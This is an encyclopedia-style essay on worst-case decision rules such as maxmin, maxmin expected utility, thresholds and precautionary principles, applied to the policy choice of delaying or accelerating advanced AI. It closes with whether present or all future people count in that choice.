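# Worst-case reasoning about slowing down or speeding up AI

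## The choice between slowing and speeding up AI, and what a worst-case rule is

Worst-case reasoning about the pace of AI means choosing whether to delay or accelerate advanced AI by comparing how badly each could end. A company can slow AI by holding back a model, a government by restricting what companies train, and several governments by agreeing on a limit. Delay means reaching a given level of AI capability later than by default, and acceleration means reaching it sooner, or refusing to slow down when slowing is the alternative.

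Worst-case reasoning usually favors delay, because the disaster people have in mind is an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone. But during a delay, a careless competitor might build advanced AI first, people would keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and a pandemic or nuclear war could occur. If one of these is the worst possible outcome, the same rule favors speeding up.

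### Who wants to slow down, and who objects

The most drastic proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's, and they want a global ban. Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's companion site, states would agree not to build superintelligence or do anything that "materially advances" toward it, since nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. A similar agreement, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22.

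Some countries might refuse to sign a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that leaders who understood the danger would see "a race to suicide" and stay out of it. They grant that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, might take the gamble, but they think those odds are badly wrong. They would accept military force against a country that refused. They suggest that eighty years of delay might be enough.

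Others want to slow the approach to superintelligence without banning it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would then scale up gradually and in the open.

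The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that asks for less than either of these proposals. It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the number of signers above 1,200. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

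Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the 1,200 signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause"; they want to be able to have one later. Yudkowsky and Soares considered this sort of plan, which is to build the ability to pause now and decide later whether to use it. They advised against it because they think matters are already out of hand and may not get clearer in time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a prominent signer, has since moved some way toward their view. He wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

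The signers say competitive pressure keeps a worried company from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all of them do better if all hold back than if all press on.

The best-known polemic for speeding up AI is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that forgoing superintelligence is not a safe baseline for judging the risks of building it, because about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Critics of AI development have compared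 it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers the comparison with a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Surgery may kill the patient at once, but the chance of dying from the untreated disease grows with each month. He does not conclude that speed is always best, and his life-expectancy model, which counts only people now alive, often favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

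### Risk and deep uncertainty

Worst-case rules are meant for disputes like this one, where nobody knows the odds. A roulette player faces risk in the technical sense, because anyone can work out the chance of each outcome. Under deep uncertainty, people lack such numbers. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term broadly, as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its various states are, or how to value the results. This section compares decision rules, so it needs only a narrower definition, in which a situation is deeply uncertain if nobody can defend a single probability for each outcome.

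AI seems to fit. Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's full proposal, mentions other experts who put the chance at "only" 10 percent. There are no past cases of superintelligence to help us work out which estimate is closer.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, doubts that a decision-maker is ever unable to assign probabilities, if vague ones count. His objection weakens the case for rules that ignore probabilities altogether, but it has much less force against rules that use a range of them.

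### Three rules and one egg

A cook making an omelet wonders whether to add one more egg, which may be rotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses this standard example to introduce expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The large omelet might have a utility of 8, the small one 6 and a ruined one 0.

To maximize expected utility, the cook multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the higher sum. If one egg in ten is rotten, cracking the egg has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is more than the certain 6. The two options are equal if one egg in four is rotten.

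Maxmin (also spelled maximin) doesn't use probabilities. The cook picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Cracking the egg could end at 0 and leaving it cannot end below 6, so the cook leaves it in the carton, even if only one egg in a million is rotten. This is why many people find the rule unreasonable. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection to John Rawls's theory of justice in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, arguing that the principle leads to absurd decisions. The objection is strongest when the odds are well known, because a cook who has no idea where the eggs came from has a better excuse for ignoring the odds.

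Maxmin expected utility lies between the two. The cook uses a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected utility under each one, and picks the option whose lowest result is highest. The choice can depend greatly on how wide the set is. If the chance of a rotten egg is between 1 and 10 percent, the lowest expected utility for cracking the egg is 7.2, and the cook cracks it. If the range extends to 50 percent, the lowest is 4, and the cook does not crack it.

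Some evidence suggests that people think this way. In a puzzle devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in unknown proportion. When offered $100 for correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn from the urn, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. Maxmin expected utility fits both. If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

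The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its formal basis in 1989. They listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if following this rule with some particular set of probabilities. The most important condition is uncertainty aversion: someone who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture is a hedge. The set of probabilities is derived from the person's preferences and isn't determined by any body of evidence. Two people could therefore both follow the rule, read the same research on AI, and still disagree about whether to slow down.

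In the omelet example, both worst-case rules lean toward doing nothing because cracking the egg is what could ruin the meal. If leaving the egg alone carried that risk instead, maxmin would favor cracking it.

### Hazard rates and curvature

Two pieces of mathematics come up again and again in models of AI timing, and neither is hard.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Take a house with a 1 percent hazard of burning down each year. Over twelve years the hazard adds up to a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. The probability of a fire in that time is a little lower than 12 percent, because the later years only matter if the house is still standing. To get the exact figure, cut the period into many short steps and multiply together the chances of surviving each one. The product approaches exp(−H), so

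probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−H).

For H = 0.12 this gives about 11 percent. When H is small, the probability is nearly equal to H. When H reaches 1, the probability is only 63 percent, and it stays below 100 percent however large H grows. Bostrom's heart patient faces a continuing hazard while the disease goes untreated, and a one-off risk from surgery.

Curvature is about how much more is worth. For most people an extra $1,000 means less once they are rich, and economists call a utility function with this property concave. The standard form, with c for consumption, is

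u(c) = constant + c^(1−gamma) / (1−gamma).

Gamma, the curvature, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. At gamma = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of c replaces it. The constant matters when extinction is possible, because it sets how good it is to be alive at a given level of consumption compared with not being alive.

If today's consumption, c, is 1, log utility rises by about 0.69 with every doubling. A thousandfold rise therefore adds about ten times as much as one doubling, and utility has no upper limit. With gamma = 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c, so the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and no amount of growth can add more than 1. A thousandfold rise then adds just under twice as much as the first doubling. Utility has an upper limit whenever gamma exceeds 1, so the choice of gamma can determine whether a gamble on explosive economic growth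 looks attractive or reckless.

A concave utility function makes people cautious, but in a different way from maxmin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, and a concave utility function describes that preference. The other would enjoy both cups equally but wants a guaranteed minimum, which is closer to a worst-case rule.

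### What could make delay the worst case

Three claims, if true, would put the worst outcome on the side of delay.

1. *A less careful rival gets there first.* The worry concerns a unilateral slowdown, meaning a delay by one developer or country that its rivals have not agreed to match. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down by itself would risk ceding ground to less cautious competitors. US labs and policymakers have the same fear about China, Axios reported, where developers of models with freely downloadable weights are closing the gap. On this view the dangerous system arrives anyway, and worse people or worse methods produce it.

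2. *People die who could have lived.* Andreessen and Bostrom both argue this way. The loss is spread over many years and many separate deaths, and it depends on AI actually delivering the cures. Whether it can rank beside extinction depends partly on whose lives count, those of people now alive or those of everyone who might ever live.

3. *Something else destroys civilization in the meantime.* Bostrom expects the background level of existential risk to rise as powerful technologies other than AI emerge, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could help to counter new bioweapons and avoid wars. In the language of hazard rates, each year of waiting adds to H.

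## How the list of outcomes decides what maxmin recommends

A worst-case rule can account for a careless rival, or a pandemic that strikes during a delay, only if someone has included it in the outcome space, the list of possible outcomes. People tend to draw up this list quickly and spend more effort arguing about the rule, but with maxmin a single added outcome can change the recommendation from delay to acceleration.

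### What each rule takes as given

The statistician Abraham Wald presented maxmin in a 1950 book. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, states it compactly. Each option a has a utility u(a, s) in each possible state of the world s. The value of an option is its lowest utility in any state,

W(a) = min over s of u(a, s),

and the decision-maker takes the option with the highest W. Wald counted losses where Nehama counts gains, so he called the rule minimax. (Minimax regret, which measures each outcome against the best one available in the same state, is a different rule.)

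To apply Wald's rule, someone only has to list the options and states and rank the outcomes from worst to best. The rule doesn't require exact utilities, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), the working-paper version of their 1989 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler quote Wald's view that the rule is generally reasonable when a probability distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

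Maxmin expected utility also needs the sizes of the utilities and a set C of probability distributions over the states. In symbols, the value of an option is

V(a) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(a, s).

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, C is closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every mixture of two distributions in it. If C contains every possible distribution, the rule is the same as Wald's, because for each option, one of those distributions puts all its weight on the option's worst state. If C contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility.

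Gilboa and Schmeidler derive C from a person's preferences but, like Wald, they take the states as given. Leaving a state off the list amounts to giving it zero probability under every distribution in C.

### One more state

Suppose a government can let its leading AI developer press ahead or make it wait. The officials in charge think the world may be in one of three states:

| | Ordinary | Unsafe if rushed | Careless rival |
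|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Delay | 90 | 90 | −10 |

In the ordinary state, AI is safe at either speed, and waiting only loses some of the benefits. In "unsafe if rushed", pressing ahead causes a disaster that more time for safety work would have prevented. In "careless rival", a less careful developer takes the lead if the front-runner waits, and causes a disaster slightly worse than the one the front-runner would have caused. The numbers are invented, and the example doesn't specify whose welfare they measure.

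If the officials list only the ordinary state and "unsafe if rushed", the worst outcome is 0 for acceleration and 90 for delay, so maxmin favors delay. If they add the rival to the list, the worst outcome of delay drops to −10 while that of acceleration stays at 0, so maxmin favors acceleration. If they decide that the rival's disaster is no worse than their own and score it 0, the two options tie.

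On the full list, maxmin compares only the 0 and the −10. Its recommendation would stay the same if the officials raised the payoff of acceleration in the ordinary state from 100 to a million, or learned that the rival is almost certainly harmless. Changing the −10 to 1 would switch the recommendation back to delay. The probability of the rival state affects the choice only if the officials can rule that state out altogether.

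The list of options matters too. A compromise that gave the average of the two rows in every state would yield 95, 45 and 35. Its worst outcome, 35, is far better than 0 or −10. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty-aversion condition describes this kind of hedge. Such a compromise may not exist for the pace of AI, since a developer going at half speed could conceivably both rush the safety work and lose the lead.

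### Limits on the probabilities

Call the probability of "unsafe if rushed" q and that of "careless rival" r. The ordinary state gets whatever is left over. The expected utilities are then

accelerate: 100 − 100q − 20r

delay: 90 − 100r.

Suppose the officials think that q could be anything up to 0.4 and r anything up to 0.5. Both options do worst when q and r are at these upper limits. The lowest expected utility is then 50 for acceleration and 40 for delay, so maxmin expected utility favors acceleration. If the officials can lower the limit on r to 0.3, acceleration's lowest expected utility rises to 54 and delay's to 60, so maxmin favors delay. With the limit on q still at 0.4, maxmin favors delay whenever the limit on r is below 0.375. More generally, as long as the two limits add up to no more than 1, maxmin favors delay if the limit on q is greater than 0.1 plus 0.8 times the limit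 on r.

Under this rule, adding an unlikely outcome to the list changes the result only slightly. When a rival with at most a 1 percent chance of mattering is added, the lowest expected utility of delay drops from 90 to 89. Under plain maxmin, the same addition lowers delay's worst outcome from 90 to −10. Using probabilities therefore fixes the oversensitivity to new entries. People can still disagree about the probability limits, but they can at least bring evidence about them.

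They can still disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes a choice whose expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set from one whose minimum expected utility is at least as high. With the original limits of 0.4 and 0.5, acceleration meets only the second, weaker standard, because delay has the higher expected utility, 90 to 60, when q is 0.4 and r is 0. Acceleration is higher, 90 to 40, when q is 0 and r is 0.5.

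Experts on AI disagree about how likely different outcomes are. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who has to combine conflicting beliefs, and its opening example is how to regulate AI. The planner wants to respect people's beliefs and tastes but fears that the beliefs are wrong. Mudekereza proves that, under one condition for respecting unanimous preferences, such a planner never averages the beliefs and instead adopts one person's. Combining beliefs would make the probabilities depend on the policy under discussion, which a planner seeking robustness wants to avoid.

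Whose belief the planner adopts could matter a great deal in the AI example. An expert who puts q at 0.4 and r at 0.1 would favor delay by 80 to 58, and one who puts q at 0.1 and r at 0.5 would favor acceleration by 80 to 40. The 2026 revision, Mudekereza's *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, keeps the result and notes that avoiding it would require people to have different tastes and share some beliefs. When the planner does combine beliefs, people who consider a narrower range of probabilities get more weight. In the AI debate, this would favor the most confident people, who are not obviously the best informed.

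The paper has only limited bearing on the pace of AI because Mudekereza takes the list of states as given and does not compare delay with acceleration. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the planner does not fear that the beliefs are wrong, so the result is not an objection to that rule.

### Extinction on both sides

Someone who takes both dangers seriously may think either could kill everyone. Extinction is equally bad whether a rival or one's own developer causes it, so both disasters score 0 and plain maxmin gives no answer.

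Maxmin expected utility usually still gives a recommendation. With the rival's disaster scored at 0 and the original limits of 0.4 and 0.5, the lowest expected utilities are 50 for acceleration and 45 for delay. With the limit on r at 0.3, they are 54 and 63. The rule gives no recommendation only if C is so wide that it allows for certain extinction under either option, or if the officials give extinction a utility of minus infinity, since then any chance of extinction, however small, makes an option's expected utility minus infinity too.

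People who want to stay with plain maxmin need a way to break the tie. An obvious one is to compare the next-worst outcomes. From worst to best, acceleration gives 0, 80 and 100, and delay gives 0, 90 and 90. Delay wins because its next-worst outcome is 90, compared with 80 for acceleration.

But suppose an official splits the careless-rival state into two, one where the rival is a foreign company and one where it is domestic, with the same payoffs in each. Acceleration now gives 0, 80, 80 and 100, while delay gives 0, 0, 90 and 90. The next-worst outcome is 80 for acceleration and 0 for delay, so acceleration wins, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

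Nehama found this flaw using an example about concerts. Alice wants to go to the same concert as Bob and would prefer Bach to Stravinsky, but she does not know which he will attend. If she compares next-worst outcomes, she chooses Bach. But if she counts Bob attending Stravinsky as two possibilities, one for each of two soccer teams he might support, the same method leads her to choose Stravinsky.

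Nehama's remedy is to break ties by the best outcome. It follows from three requirements on a decision rule:

- An option that is at least as good in every state is never the less preferred one.
- Renaming the states changes nothing.
- Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing.

Nehama proves that any rule meeting all three requirements depends only on an option's best and worst outcomes. Leonid Hurwicz's "optimism-pessimism" rule, which takes a weighted average of the two, also fits this description when the weight is the same for every option. A rule that considers the outcomes in between, as the next-worst method does, therefore fails at least one of the requirements.

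In the AI example, breaking the tie by comparing the best outcomes favors acceleration, 100 to 90. The decision then depends entirely on whether an early success is worth more than a late one, which is an odd result for worst-case reasoning. An advocate of delay could reply that a more patient civilization would eventually make better use of AI. If that raised the best payoff of delay above 100, the same method would favor delay.

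### Finer lists and longer horizons

Splitting an outcome into identical halves doesn't change what plain maxmin recommends, but few real splits produce identical halves. The 0 for rushing AI may stand for a range of accidents, some contained by the developer and some not. If the officials list these separately, as 50 and −50, the worst outcome of acceleration becomes −50 and maxmin favors delay. A supporter of acceleration can respond by splitting up the rival's disasters, which may range down to −80, and maxmin favors acceleration again. Each side gains by describing the other's disaster in more detail. This can continue until both options include extinction, or whatever else the two sides consider the worst possible outcome, and then the options tie.

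Probabilities protect against this only if people assign them to the danger as a whole. When r is at most 0.3, delay wins by 60 to 54. If the officials split the rival into a foreign and a domestic one and allow each a probability of up to 0.3, they implicitly raise the limit for rivals as a whole to 0.6. The lowest expected utilities then become 48 for acceleration and 30 for delay, so acceleration wins.

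The choice of time horizon can have the same effect. Suppose a rushed system could fail within three years, while a rival would need five to build something dangerous. If officials look three years ahead, they find no disaster from delay, and maxmin recommends waiting. If they look ten years ahead, they find the −10, and maxmin recommends against waiting. Over several centuries, a war or pandemic could end civilization whichever option they choose, so the options tie again.

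This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A safety researcher can probably think of twenty ways for a rushed system to fail and one or two for a delay to go wrong. The reverse may be true for a defense planner.

### Harsanyi's objection

To show that maxmin leads to absurd decisions, Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so under maxmin the New Yorker should take the bad job. Harsanyi said that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or get married. He thought the basic trouble was that the rule violates continuity, because an event can determine what people do no matter how unlikely it becomes.

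This example also depends on the list of outcomes. Harsanyi treated the chance of dying in New York from some other cause as zero. If a fatal traffic accident in New York is on the list, death is the worst outcome of both jobs and maxmin gives no answer. Similarly, someone who stays at home to avoid crossing the street could die in a fire. With a full list, maxmin is more likely to give no answer than an overcautious one. Harsanyi's objection survives in a different form, because a rule that gives no answer is hardly better than one that gives an absurd answer.

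One reply is that the odds of a plane crash are well known, and maxmin is only for cases where they are not. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for paying special attention to the worst case. Some people do so because they cannot assign sharp probabilities. They can make this reply and agree with Harsanyi about the plane. Others think bad outcomes deserve extra weight whether or not the probabilities are known. They need a different reply, perhaps that the extra weight should be large but not unlimited.

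Maxmin expected utility avoids the problem, as it did with the egg. If the New Yorker is sure that a crash is very unlikely and prefers the Chicago job strongly enough, the rule recommends taking it.

Harsanyi also claimed that maxmin gives sensible advice only where maximizing expected utility gives almost the same advice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greg Bognar later made a similar argument about climate policy. His alternative to maxmin is to treat all states as equally probable when nobody knows the probabilities, and then maximize expected utility.

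Assigning equal probabilities still leaves the recommendation dependent on how the states are listed. With the original three states at one third each, acceleration wins by 60 to about 57. If someone divides "unsafe if rushed" into two states with the same payoffs, each of the four states gets one quarter, and delay wins by 65 to 45. Sven Ove Hansson makes a related complaint about the "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating an unfamiliar danger as if its odds were known as exactly as a casino's, which creates an illusion of control. Harsanyi's own approach avoids the dependence on the list if the probabilities come from evidence about the dangers rather than from the number of states listed, but under deep uncertainty people lack that evidence.

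### Rawls's conditions and realistic outcomes

According to course notes from Pomona College, Rawls did not think maxmin was rational in general and defended it only for unusual circumstances. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also called his principle of fairness toward the worst off and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". An objection to one is therefore not necessarily an objection to the other.

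His conditions for using the rule are fairly demanding. The decision-makers must have little or no reliable information about the probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maxmin guarantees, and the options it rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adopted these conditions for what he calls a core precautionary principle. Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Gardiner uses buying insurance as an everyday example and applies the principle mainly to climate change.

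In the AI example, delay meets Rawls's conditions as long as the rival is left off the list of outcomes. Delay guarantees 90, while acceleration could add at most 10 and could end in disaster. Once the rival is on the list, neither option meets the conditions, so they no longer support delay and don't support acceleration either. Maxmin now picks acceleration, but acceleration's guaranteed minimum is itself a disaster, and people care very much about gains above that.

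This filter is neutral because it applies the same test to both options. People will disagree about the condition on gains. Someone who will die without an early medical breakthrough would not consider the extra 10 points a small gain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This reading makes the condition easier to meet and helps the case for delay, provided that only acceleration could lead to such an outcome.

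Gardiner added that the outcomes must be "realistic", so that only credible threats count. This seems sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand that decision-makers lack information about probabilities. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, asks how anyone could recognize a realistic possibility without some idea of how probable it is. He answers that the probabilities are unclear rather than absent. There is enough evidence to take the collapse of an ice sheet seriously, but not enough to give it a precise probability. That seems right, but it weakens the case for plain maxmin, because someone with rough probabilities could use them.

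Considering only realistic outcomes may favor delay or acceleration, depending on what makes an outcome realistic. David Resnik's suggested criteria include precedent, analogy, coherence and explanatory power. Requiring precedent would tend to favor acceleration, because history contains races between rival countries but no superintelligence that escaped control. If a coherent account of how the disaster would happen is enough, both dangers probably count as realistic.

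Logic also limits how one-sided the filter can be. People who fear a careless rival because its AI might escape human control already accept that AI can do that, so they cannot drop a similar accident in their own country from the list as science fiction. They might say that their own developer is far more careful, but that is a claim about probability, and it needs evidence. The argument doesn't apply to someone who fears that the rival would keep control of its AI and use it for conquest.

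*There is no core to precaution* criticizes Gardiner's project more broadly, arguing that no single decision rule captures precaution. It offers a collection of practices from navigation as a better model.

### A minimum probability

A more exact way to keep fantasies off the list is to ignore any danger below some minimum probability, which lawyers and philosophers call a de minimis threshold. Hopster applies this threshold first, and only then the common idea about precaution that the greater the catastrophe, the less evidence people need before acting. Otherwise, he says, fears about the health effects of 5G phone networks could justify a ban merely because the imagined harm is so great.

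With plain maxmin, raising the threshold can switch the recommendation from acceleration to delay and back again. Suppose the officials' best estimates are 8 percent for "unsafe if rushed" and 3 percent for "careless rival". With a threshold of 1 percent, both dangers stay on the list and maxmin recommends acceleration. With a threshold of 5 percent, "careless rival" drops out and maxmin recommends delay. With a threshold of 10 percent, both drop out, leaving only the ordinary state, and maxmin recommends acceleration again. Dividing an outcome can also change the result. If the threshold is 5 percent and someone divides "unsafe if rushed" into two kinds of accident at 4 percent each, both drop out and delay loses its advantage.

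Critics have said that thresholds make precaution too sensitive to where the threshold is set. Hopster answers that the threshold may be vague, but some cases are clearly above it and others clearly below. That answer works for a single far-fetched danger, such as harm from 5G, but it is less reassuring for AI, where estimates vary widely and the order in which the dangers cross the threshold can reverse the advice.

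J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson described a puzzle about estimates that people do not trust. If someone multiplies an estimated probability by the chance that the estimate is sound, a less reliable estimate gives a smaller number, and the danger is more likely to fall below the threshold. Intuitively, though, people should take more precautions when they are less certain. Hopster defends multiplication as long as the outcome is held fixed. If the worst realistic case is a one-metre rise in sea level, for example, weaker evidence for it should make people less worried about a rise of that size. The intuition comes from imagining that things could turn out even worse.

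Multiplying an estimate by people's confidence in it ignores the chance that the disaster happens even if the estimate is wrong. A 10 percent estimate held with 20 percent confidence would count as 2 percent, as though there were no danger whenever the estimate was wrong. This matters for AI because a threshold that looks the same for both sides tends to remove whichever danger people have studied less. That danger could be an accident with a new kind of system or the response of a secretive rival, so the bias can favor either speeding up or slowing down.

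### Equal scrutiny

A rule about the burden of proof can be less even-handed than a threshold. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, puts the burden on "the proponent of an activity". If the activity is building advanced AI, the developers have to show that it is safe. But stopping everyone else from building it, and enforcing that, is also an activity, so its proponents would bear the burden too. Hopster notes that people can describe the same choice as action or inaction. For example, they can see carbon emissions as the normal state of affairs or as a reckless experiment that should be stopped.

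The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. Applied consistently, his advice would also cover gloomy forecasts about delay, so people who apply it only to new technologies build in a preference for delay. Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to do good, which also tends to favor delay. Deaths from diseases that AI might have cured could then count as lost benefits, which matter less than deaths an AI system causes. This distinction is a moral premise that someone may have good reasons to hold, but it does not follow from uncertainty.

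Cass Sunstein used this symmetry to argue against precaution in general. Nearly every policy carries some risk, so a strong rule against risky policies would forbid both regulating and not regulating. The usual reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Alan Randall, is that precaution applies only to severe dangers and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equally balanced. This reply works well for most chemicals but is weaker for AI, because under two-sided uncertainty either choice could lead to catastrophe. Peterson once proposed ruling out every option with any chance of an outcome below some minimum. If that minimum is 10, his proposal rules out both delay and acceleration in the AI example, which leaves the officials with no options.

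Daniel Steel's approach deals with this problem most directly. He requires that a precautionary principle never recommend against a precaution it also recommends. Somebody who wants to delay AI has to ask whether the delay could itself cause a catastrophe, and judge that possibility by the same standard of evidence as the catastrophe they hope to prevent. If both catastrophes meet the standard, the principle rules out both delay and acceleration, so it can't be used to choose between them. Steel then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence at which the principle's recommendations are consistent.

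In the AI example, this means raising the standard of evidence until only one of the two disasters meets it. The officials should delay if there is better evidence that rushed AI is unsafe than that a rival would take over, and they should not delay if the evidence of a rival takeover is better. The test is neutral between the two disasters, and it gives people a reason to investigate the one they find less interesting. But a small difference in the evidence can remove a disaster from consideration entirely, even one that would be much worse than the other. And if the evidence for both is about equally good, no standard separates them, so the officials would have to look for another option or go back to comparing probabilities.

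## Whether present people or all future people count

The officials' table doesn't specify whose welfare the payoffs measure. If only people alive today count, the loss from extinction is the rest of their lives, about 40 years each on average. If everyone who might ever be born counts too, those years are a tiny part of the loss. This choice heavily affects which disaster is worst and how much harm a year of delay does.

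### Astronomical waste

On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts even if our choice decides whether they exist. *Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003) applies this view to delays in developing advanced technology. Such technology could support an enormous number of happy people in the part of the universe humanity can reach, and every year without it wastes resources that could have sustained them. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay would lose about 100 trillion potential lives, even if all these people had ordinary biological bodies.

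Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being, should put safety first despite this seemingly overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up almost none of the time available, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

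The arithmetic is short. Suppose a civilization that survives can flourish for T years, and its chance of surviving is p. If a delay of D years raises that chance to p + 0.01, the delay is worthwhile as long as

(p + 0.01) × (T − D) > p × T, which means D < T × 0.01 / (p + 0.01).

If T is a billion years and p is 0.99, the limit on D is ten million years. If p is 0.5, it is almost twenty million.

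The result assumes that the delay itself is safe, so it doesn't always favor waiting. If some other catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilization each year, waiting ten or twenty years cancels the gain. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so a pause that never ended would count as one. On the impersonal view, a faster path is still better than a slower one if its total risk is lower.

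A person-affecting view puts more weight on speed, as Bostrom remarked in the same paper. Such a view considers only how things go for people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. If none of them will live long enough to benefit from the new technology, extinction would take some 40 years of life from each, which is terrible but comparable with other great human tragedies. If some of them might live long enough, they would lose a great deal in an extinction, but just as much by dying of old age a year before a cure for aging arrives.

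The two views differ hugely on how long a delay is justified to reduce extinction risk. Each year 62 million people die, a little under 1 percent of everyone alive. If a successful launch would have saved them all, a year of delay is about as bad for present people as one percentage point of extinction risk. On the impersonal view, which counts all future people, that percentage point is as bad as a delay of ten million years.

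### Which people count

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* says that person-affecting views often start from two claims. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person, and the second is that existing can't be better for a person than not existing. Together, these claims imply that nobody has a duty to create happy people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's summary that we favor "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

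Thornley sorts these views by whom they treat as extra:

- Presentism treats everyone not yet alive as extra.
- Actualism leaves out only people who never come to exist.
- Necessitarianism leaves out people whose existence depends on our choice.
- Comparativism leaves out people who exist in only one of the two outcomes being compared.
- Harm-minimization views measure how far each person falls short of the best they could have had, and nobody can fall short in an outcome where they don't exist.

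On all of these views, people who are never born because humanity died out have lost nothing.

Necessitarianism excludes most of the people of the next century because of the non-identity problem. Somebody will be born whether or not AI slows down, but the pace of AI affects who it is. Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, and a small change in the timing of conception would have produced somebody else. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. AI would also affect who is born by changing where people work and whom they meet. After a few generations, hardly anyone in a world with early superintelligence would have existed if it had come late.

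In a well-known example from Parfit, a community uses up its natural resources, so people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the later people would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so as long as their lives are worth living, the choice is worse for no one. A government that rushed AI to get cures sooner, and left a damaged but bearable world to the people of 2300, could defend its choice the same way.

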